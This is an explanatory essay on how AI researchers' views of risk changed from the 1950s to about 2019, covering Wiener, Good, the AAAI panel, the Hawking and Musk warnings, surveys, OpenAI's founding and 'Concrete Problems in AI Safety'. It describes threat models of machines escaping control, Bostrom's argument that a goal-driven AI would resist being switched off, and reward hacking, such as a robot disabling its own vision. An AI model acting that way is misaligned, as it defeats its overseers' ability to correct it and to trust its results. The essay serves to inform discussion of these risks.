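# Has the AI research community's attitude to risk and societal implications changed since the mid-2010s?

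## What counts as a change of attitude, and where the field stood before 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build machines that perceive, learn, reason and act, and study how those machines work. In 2014 and 2015, several famous people outside the field, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, warned that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Many AI researchers dismissed the warnings. Since then, researchers have written ethics principles, some conferences have asked authors to consider the possible consequences of their papers, and companies have begun testing their models for dangerous abilities. By 2026, the heads of several of those companies were calling for a slower pace. These events suggest that attitudes have changed, but they don't prove it on their own.

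Different parts of a community change at different speeds. Its members can learn to talk about risk within months, a conference may need a year or two to change its rules, and working habits may not change at all. Turnover can also shift average opinion without anyone changing their mind. If thousands of newcomers care about safety while everyone who was active in 2014 thinks as before, the community has still changed, but that is not evidence that the warnings, or the arguments that followed them, persuaded anyone.

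### Whose attitude, and to what

The AI research community consists of the people who produce AI research in universities, institutes and companies. It excludes founders, investors and others who only comment on AI, such as Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak. The distinction is less clear at the top of the large companies, where the same person may direct a laboratory and raise its money.

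These researchers' attitudes can concern quite different things. Societal implications are the effects of AI on people beyond its users and builders: on jobs, fairness, privacy, politics and security. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A risk assessment is a deliberate attempt to identify what harm a piece of research or a system could do, how likely the harm is and what would prevent it. Someone who takes societal implications or existential risk seriously might carry out a risk assessment, but many researchers who worry about them never do.

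### Statements, rules and conduct

Evidence about attitudes comes in three kinds. Statements are what researchers say in interviews, open letters and survey answers. They are easy to find and take little effort to make. Rules are what the field's institutions require, such as a conference's conditions for accepting a paper. Conduct is what researchers do when they have to give something up, such as a publication, a job or a lead over a rival.

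Rules are worth looking at because they bind people who would not have volunteered. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up a review board for AI grant proposals at Stanford. In *ESR* (2021), their account of the board, they point out that checklists and drop-in consultations help only those who choose to use them, whereas a grant condition applies to everyone who wants the money. They also concede that an organisation can comply on paper without changing its behaviour. Critics call the worst version of this "ethics washing", which means adopting the language or appearance of ethical concern without changing conduct.

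People can follow a rule in good faith and still do little of the thinking it was meant to prompt. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list any environmental, health, societal or ethical concerns that their work might raise. Very few addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they had no guidance on how to assess impacts and felt "out of their depth".

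A change of attitude would therefore have to reach ordinary researchers, not only the people who sign letters and sit on panels. It would have to outlast the news story that prompted it. It would also have to hold when acting on it requires sacrifice, since a researcher who favours caution only until it delays a paper has mostly changed how they talk about risk. Surveys that repeat the same question over several years, with the same wording, are the best check on ordinary researchers' opinions, but they don't measure what respondents would give up to act on those opinions.

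### AI ethics and AI safety

Concern about AI has also grown along two separate lines, ethics and safety, and one can grow without the other. AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, privacy and other social harms of AI systems. A typical finding is that a program for recognising gender in photographs makes more errors on women with dark skin. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing unintended or catastrophic harm, and much of it concerns systems more capable than any that existed when the work began. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes ethics research as concerned with injustice and tangible harm, and safety research as mainly trying to anticipate risks from AI capabilities.

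*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served and what older inequity the system has copied.

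Safety and ethics researchers also criticize each other. Ethics researchers have argued that attention to improbable catastrophes draws money and talent away from harms that are happening now, mostly to people with little power. Researchers on the engineering side complain that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The divide may be narrower than that figure suggests, because they sorted papers by keyword, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

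The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are somewhat anachronistic for the period before 2014. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields have older roots, such as technology ethics and safety engineering, but took formal shape only from the mid-2010s. Before then, there were scattered warnings from individuals, some of which now read like safety arguments and some like ethics arguments.

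### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After the Second World War, he concluded that he had a duty to speak. In autobiographical passages quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he describes deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new developments.

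Wiener's fullest technical statement of the danger is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*. It starts from checkers programs that learned by adjusting how much weight they gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener inferred that the designer of a learning machine loses an effective understanding of how it reaches its conclusions. Machines also act much faster than people, so human criticism may arrive too late to matter. If nobody can intervene in time, "we had better be quite sure" that the machine's purpose is the one we want. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles. In a worse example, a machine trained on war games might secure a victory on points even if the nation did not survive.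 AI safety researchers still work on this problem of machines that pursue their objectives too literally.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. In the best-known version of his argument, from 1965, he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. It would also surpass humans at designing machines, so each generation could build a better successor. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research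 that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge preserves when quoting him in *Technological Singularity*.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, judges that the article was "largely unappreciated at the time" and that later discussion took place mostly outside universities, on internet forums and at workshops of the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers, a philosopher who thought the argument deserved a better reception, suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. The institute's own case,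 set out by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, builds directly on Good. The people who kept the idea alive were therefore mostly not AI researchers.

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a very simple program that conversed by typed text. People's reactions shocked him. Users wanted private conversations with it and therapists proposed automated therapy, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews. Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* left open whether AI was possible but attacked some of its uses. RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, describes the book's purpose as showing that computers ought not to do certain things and that researchers ought not to pursue certain kinds of research.

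John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", responded to this warning with a hostile review of the book, cautioning outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum (1976) called the suggestion "bizarre and absurd". Ben Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, praised McCarthy's review but also wrote, in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), that the book contained important concerns "obscured by harsh and sometimes shrill accusations". Researchers would complain about the tone of later warnings in nearly the same terms.

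### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The closest thing to a collective opinion from before 2014 comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's terms of reference explicitly included the possible loss of human control over intelligent machines, and cited Good. Its 25 members were prominent researchers, including Horvitz, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. After months of discussion by email and telephone, most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The site was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments.

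*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by the panel's two chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs considered the comparison with 1975 limited because the biologists had faced sudden, fast-moving developments, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own practitioners found somewhat disappointing.

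Panel members still wanted more research on verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that its likelihood could become a technical question. A second subgroup worried about privacy and about malware that learns, and urged defensive research before criminals used such methods. A third considered legal liability for autonomous systems, decisions about medical treatment and weapons targeting, and machines that display emotions they do not have. Six members presented the deliberations that July at IJCAI, the field's international joint conference, in a one-hour session, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

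Some of the field's leading researchers had therefore considered the risk of losing control of AI. They found it improbable and regarded public fear as the more pressing problem. It is unclear how far they represented everyone else, because the panel was a selection of eminent researchers, nobody polled the wider membership, and the surviving summary is the chairs' own. The summary is also only a record of statements, and the interim report proposed research and outreach but no new requirements for anyone.

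Both chairs later revisited the subject. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo founding a long-term programme at Stanford, listed loss of control as one of 18 topics worth studying, but expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Bart Selman of Cornell looked back on the panel about five years later in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides. He recalled that members had seen "no high urgency" and had found outside warnings too alarmist, but he reported a change of sentiment since then among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, without giving a count. He attributed the change mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. If he was right, the field's own results influenced researchers at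 least as much as any celebrity did.

### Why ethics boards did not review AI research

Before 2014, AI researchers also worked under almost no rules about the effects of their results on society. Universities had ethics committees, and in the United States an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. But the governing regulation, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2009), does not cover most of what AI researchers do. It defines a "human subject" as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. It exempts studies of existing, publicly available data.

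Suppose a team downloads a million public photographs and develops a better method of recognising faces. The team has interacted with nobody and its data are public, so the board has nothing to review. If a government later uses the method to track down dissidents, the people harmed were never subjects of the research. A board might have jurisdiction if the team had paid volunteers to pose, but it still could not weigh that outcome, because under the regulation it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) kept that sentence. Research that a company funds itself can fall outside the regulation altogether.

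Bernstein and colleagues describe the gap as one between harm to human subjects and harm to human society, and note that most AI research therefore escaped review. The situation in Europe was similar. Every EU-funded project goes through an ethics review, but *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual-use research on language technology, finds that boards in machine learning typically look at projects with human annotators or participants and rarely at wider societal impacts.

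There were partial exceptions. Microsoft set up an internal research ethics programme in 2013 that considered effects on communities as well as individuals. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications partly on their "broader impacts", though Prunkl and colleagues observe that the wording of such criteria gives applicants little reason to mention bad ones. They also point to networking research, a neighbouring part of computer science, where several conferences reserve the right to examine the ethics of a paper themselves. In 2015 one of these conferences, SIGCOMM, published a study of internet censorship that had run tests through thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. The programme committee attached a statement noting the ethical controversy.

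The absence of review is weak evidence about what AI researchers privately thought, because they did not write the federal regulation, which was written with medicine and psychology in mind. But a research community could set its own requirements without waiting for the government, as the networking conferences did. The large AI conferences had not yet done so.

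## 2014 to 2016: Warnings from Hawking, Musk, Gates and Wozniak, and how researchers answered

The AAAI panel of 2008–09 thought humans were unlikely to lose control of AI and wanted experts to reassure the public. Five years later, several famous people in science and technology began to express that fear. Hawking, Musk, Gates and Wozniak described different dangers on different timescales, though reporters often treated their warnings as a single message. Gates and Wozniak soon changed their emphasis.

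### What the four men said

In May 2014 the Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion piece by Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had co-written the field's standard textbook. They wrote that in the near term, armies might use weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great economic disruption. Further ahead, machines might redesign themselves repeatedly, as Good had suggested, until people could no longer control them. The four complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on these questions.

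In December 2014, a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about his new voice system. He answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking*. He thought such a system might "take off on its own" and that people, who evolve slowly, could not compete with it. Newspapers repeated his line about the end of the human race.

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, had heard about the danger from Demis Hassabis, an AI researcher who co-founded the company DeepMind. *The control key* (2023) recounts that Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory after the two met at a conference in 2012. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats.

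In August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, 2014). On 24 October, answering an audience question at MIT, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He also compared developing AI to summoning a demon and favoured some regulatory oversight. He gave no date for a catastrophe and little explanation of how it would happen.

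Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more specific about timing. On 28 January 2015 a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* reproduces his answer. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, without being superintelligent, which he thought should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", the machines would be intelligent enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. In an interview the week before, though, he had said he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

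Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told the Australian Financial Review in March 2015 that the future was "scary and very bad for people". Entis reported in *The Future of AI Is ‘Scary and Very Bad for People’* (2015) that he expected machines to outthink their owners and then "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". He wondered whether people would end up as gods, family pets or ants. By June he had decided that people would be pets, and this no longer worried him. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, describes him telling a conference in Austin that AI would turn out "really good for humans". He said machines would need hundreds of years to reach that level and would by then be wise enough to look after nature, including people. Wozniak had reversed his conclusion in three months without pointing to new evidence, so researchers had some reason to discount both versions.

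### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the reasoning that the short public warnings lacked. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He argued that intelligence puts few limits on a system's goals, so a very capable machine might have goals that include nothing people value. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore compete with humanity for resources, even without malice. Bostrom thought people would find it hard to specify a goal that was safe to pursue without limit, and that the machine might stop them from correcting a mistake.

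Wiener and Good had anticipated parts of this. Bostrom connected the parts, defended them at book length, and concluded that work on control should begin well before anyone knew how to build such a machine. He wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. Many of his critics missed this, perhaps because they had met the book through Musk's tweets. The New York Times (2018) described the book's effect on the discussion of AI as "outsized" and added that some people would call it fear-mongering.

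### The researchers' replies

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2008–09 panel who had become chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. He compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. A forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), quotes his reasoning that Mars might have a serious population problem centuries after people settled it, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Ng thought that human-level AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away and that nobody could usefully prepare for it yet. In a February 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" to such a danger from the systems that engineers were then building.

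Ng did worry about AI's effects on society. In March 2016 he repeated the Mars comparison while predicting that robots would take people's jobs (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he argued that hype about evil AI helped hide the more serious problem of job displacement (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Ng, an engineer and executive, was making a complaint similar to that of AI ethics researchers, who say that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harm.

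The press found other researchers who agreed with him. Days after Gates's Reddit session, Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), in which a journalist gathered the views of several specialists. He said he had chosen them for their experience with machine learning, not for their opinions. He also questioned Vicarious, an AI start-up that Musk had invested in to watch the technology's progress. Musk had claimed that the leading AI companies "have taken great steps to ensure safety", but when the journalist asked Vicarious what it spent on guarding against superintelligence, he got the impression that it was doing nothing.

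Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, both told the same magazine that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. On this view, a system can be very good at answering questions without wanting anything or acting on its own. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni as saying that this confusion was the "one simple reason" why the dystopian vision was wrong. LeCun later added that he could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine.

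This is a good reply to science-fiction films but a weaker one to Bostrom, who argued that a machine with a goal would protect itself in order to achieve it, even if engineers had not given it a survival instinct. The underlying disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would build machines that pursue broad goals with little supervision. In 2015, neither side could point to an example.

Other researchers sided with the people who had warned. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) describes a symposium on the social effects of AI at NIPS, the field's main machine learning conference, in December 2015. Ng and LeCun thought general AI was too distant to discuss usefully, and both mentioned the chance of another "AI winter", a long period without progress. But Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and said it was better to prepare before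 anyone needed the answers. Gary Marcus of New York University pointed out that current systems already raised problems of security and risk.

The speakers agreed much more readily about jobs. Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge. LeCun replied that the world had survived the steam engine, but Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought technology was now changing too fast for that comparison. Ng said he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it.

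### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to answer Bostrom with data. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom the society elects for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

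| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that standard 92.5% of the respondents agreed with him about superintelligence. MIT Technology Review published his article that September with the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

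Russell had taken part in the poll and objected to Etzioni's interpretation of it. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought that most experts' estimates put too little weight on late dates, but neither saw a distant date as a reason to stop worrying. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that he could have used the same figures to announce that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

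They also answered Ng's first claim, though without naming him. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a leading expert's confidence is poor protection when a mistake would do great harm, although one case does not show that experts are usually wrong about timing.

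Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, because the poll contained no information on how dangerous the fellows thought superintelligence would be, but their own evidence was not strong either. They cited an earlier survey in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the outcome would be either "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. Across all the groups in Bostrom's survey, only 31% of the people invited had responded, and those interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer.

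In November Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not withdraw his interpretation of the poll.

### The open letter and the first grants

Etzioni, Russell and Bostrom had all signed the same open letter the year before. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, held a conference for researchers in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The letter came out at about the same time. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, dates it to 11 January and counts just over 70 signatories at that point. Thousands more signed later.

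The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. Its signatories observed that AI researchers had so far worked mostly on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document proposed topics in law, economics, computer security and mathematical verification. The signatories said people could begin to study these immediately, which contradicted Ng's claim that useful work was impossible so early. The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its signatories did not request a rule, a pause or a risk assessment.

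Many of the signatories were leading AI researchers. They included Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, and both chairs of the 2008–09 panel. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They were the leading figures in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was producing most of the recent progress. All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Hawking, Musk and Wozniak. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes neither Ng nor Gates. AAAI's *AI Magazine* later printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* as a letter to the editor.

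The letter committed its signatories to very little, so LeCun and Etzioni could sign it and still think the famous warnings were nonsense. The two founders of Vicarious were among the first 70 signatories, but weeks later the company had nothing to tell a journalist about its precautions. Still, some of the people who had suggested reassuring the public in 2009 were now telling their colleagues that making AI safe and useful to society was part of the field's work.

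Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute a few days after the letter appeared. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, adding that he agreed with them (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). The institute then invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of the money.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that helped assess the proposals, published an account of the process. It considered this the first grant programme that set out to pay mainstream academics for work on AI safety. Nearly 300 applicants sought funding. Dario Amodei, who would later run the AI company Anthropic, helped review the first round. Open Philanthropy found more good proposals than the programme could fund and added $1,186,000 of its own. By July, 37 research groups had won a total of about $7 million (Fortune, 2015),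 an average of roughly $190,000 each.

Some of the winners studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. A team at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, and other grants funded research on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. The programme covered both the distant risks that worried Musk and the nearer ones that worried Ng.

Open Philanthropy also recorded problems with the grant process. Reviewers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, even though the application was long. Some researchers from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds, and the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. The staff thought the small budgets might partly explain this, but they never got to ask the researchers who withdrew. They also expected that some winning projects would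 have found money elsewhere.

The applications are better evidence than the signatures, because a grant commits a researcher to a year or more of work. But the winners gave up little, since they were being paid and academics often adjust their topics to fit the available funding. The number of applicants shows that several hundred researchers were willing to be associated with the subject by 2015, but not how many would have worked on it without Musk's money.

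### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI, the largest new institution of the period, came from a mixture of fear and rivalry. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if advanced AI was going to be built anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). In June he proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to create the first general AI and distribute it widely, and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

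OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in pledges. Their statement, which Conn reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), is mostly about benefit and openness. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording. In OpenAI (2015), the copy of the announcement now on the company's website, the sentence ends "as possible", without the word "safely".

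Safety was one of the stated motives of OpenAI's founders, but not the only one, and they said little about how they would achieve it. Their main precaution was a structure with no shareholders, which they hoped would let them put a good outcome for everyone ahead of their own interest. Musk questioned this structure before the launch, writing in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit was "probably better", according to an email that OpenAI published during its later legal dispute with him.

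OpenAI made the subject more respectable among researchers, because Sutskever was among the most accomplished people in deep learning and Bengio agreed to advise the laboratory. It also gave people who took the danger seriously a reason to build more capable systems, since they wanted a careful organisation to develop them first. Much of the later history of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, follows from that reasoning.

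### Did the famous voices change researchers' minds?

In *The AI Wars*, Conn wrote that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that by December most accepted that it was better to consider the question sooner than later. But Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter and distributed Musk's money, and the evidence came from a symposium whose speakers had come to discuss AI's effects on society. Nobody had asked a broad sample of researchers the same questions before and after the warnings. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that nearly half of researchers wanted more safety research, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

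Where the record shows who influenced whom, researchers often influenced the celebrities. Hassabis alerted Musk, Russell helped write Hawking's article, and Musk justified his donation by pointing to the researchers who had signed the letter. The famous men therefore seem to have amplified the concerns of a minority within the field more than they converted the field from outside. Selman's explanation, that AI researchers became more concerned once machines began to see and hear, fits the timing at least as well.

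There is much better evidence that the warnings brought money and attention. Musk's donation paid for dozens of projects, most of which had no obvious alternative source of funds, and his name and money helped launch OpenAI. AAAI had Bostrom speak at its 2016 conference in Phoenix, although many of the computer scientists there found him controversial. It is hard to imagine all of this happening so quickly if the subject had stayed with the small institutes that Hawking and his co-authors listed.

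The warnings also annoyed many researchers, who objected to the suggestion that outsiders understood their systems better than they did, and the annoyance lasted. Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover* reproduces a 2017 passage in which a Bloomberg reporter wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook and similar companies found Musk's pronouncements irritating. John Giannandrea, who led AI at Google, complained of "unwarranted hype". But most of the anger was about talk of demons and killer robots, and few researchers argued against studying how to make AI reliable. The organisers of the open letter used bland wording, which helped them collect signatures from people who disliked the headlines.

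### The technologists' later views

Hawking died in 2018. The other three have kept talking about AI, with varying consistency.

In 2015 Gates had feared the machines' own goals, but by March 2016 he was describing the danger of people having too much power. In another Reddit session, which Hutt describes in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, he said he shared the view of Musk and Hawking, but he defined it as a worry about a few people controlling "a platform with extreme intelligence". He also said he had seen no concrete proposal for regulation. In March 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an interviewer asked him whether strong AI worried him. "It's fine, there's no threat", he replied, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’* (2023).

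This may be less of a reversal than it sounds. In 2015 Gates expected the danger to come a few decades after machines became useful at many jobs, and in 2023 they were only beginning to reach that point. Microsoft, the company he co-founded, was also investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. By the end of May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

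Wozniak's cheerfulness of June 2015 did not last either. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May he spoke to the BBC mainly about his worry that "bad actors" would use AI to deceive people about who they were, according to Fortune (2023). He wanted a human to take responsibility for whatever an AI system produced. In 2025 he also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

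Musk's warnings have been the most consistent. The day Gates's "no threat" remark appeared, Musk told investors that AI was "quite dangerous technology", asked for a regulator and admitted that he might have done some things to accelerate it. He was still warning about AI in 2026, when he backed a slowdown. His conduct is harder to interpret. He gave OpenAI about $38 million and left it in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's own work on AI, as Legum recounts in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). In 2023 he founded xAI, a for-profit competitor, and by November it offered a chatbot, Grok, which Fortune (2023) described as a rival to ChatGPT. He also sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

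We can infer little from Musk's twelve years of consistent warnings about how much he would give up to reduce the danger. His critics can say that he would not have joined the race if he believed his own warnings. But Altman argued in 2015 that the technology would arrive anyway, so somebody careful should build it, which gives a believer a reason to join. An investor who cared only about profit could do the same things and give the same explanation.

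## 2016 to 2019: Research agendas, ethics principles and employee protests

The open letter of January 2015 recommended research on making AI robust and beneficial but gave machine learning researchers little idea of where to begin. Researchers could not test Bostrom's arguments because they concerned machines that nobody could yet build. Ethics researchers had real systems to examine but few places to publish their findings. Between 2016 and 2019, AI safety and AI ethics each developed an ordinary research literature. Companies and governments also published dozens of statements of principle, and employees of AI companies began trying to influence what their employers did.

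### Turning accidents into experiments

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. They wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to speculation without precision. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

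- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns points for seeing no mess should not switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, even though people can't check every decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
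- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) turned a worry about accidental harm into a technical question. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward. Suppose the designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but a room contains too many other things to list, so the question is how to discourage damage without naming every object.

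Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. In the simplest version, the designer measures how far the room is from its starting state and subtracts that distance from the robot's reward. This doesn't work, because it gives the robot a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot is penalised only for changes it caused. But doing nothing can also be harmful, for instance if the robot is already carrying something heavy. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as constantly changing.

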